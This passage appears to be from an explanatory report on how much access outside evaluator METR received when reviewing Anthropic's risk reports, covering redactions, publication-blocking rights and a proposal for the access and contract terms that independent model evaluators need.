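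METR's reviews of Anthropic also show how much the terms of access can vary. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR says it had seen some of the unpublished evidence through other projects but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the conclusions stayed the same, but if it had blocked the review, readers would not have known about it.

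For the November assessment, METR received scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal surveys, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

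Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that keeping the details from the public makes METR's work harder to check. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason to withhold them from the public, but not from everyone. A government institute could read METR's full report of about 100 pages and publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

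An outside evaluator of a single model needs less access than METR had, but more than ordinary customers get. To check a claim that a model is safe, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards, the stored outputs, the answer key, a log of every earlier run (including abandoned ones) and enough time to repeat part of the test. The contract should let the developer remove dangerous or secret details but not change the conclusions or block the report, and the evaluator should be free to publish these terms.
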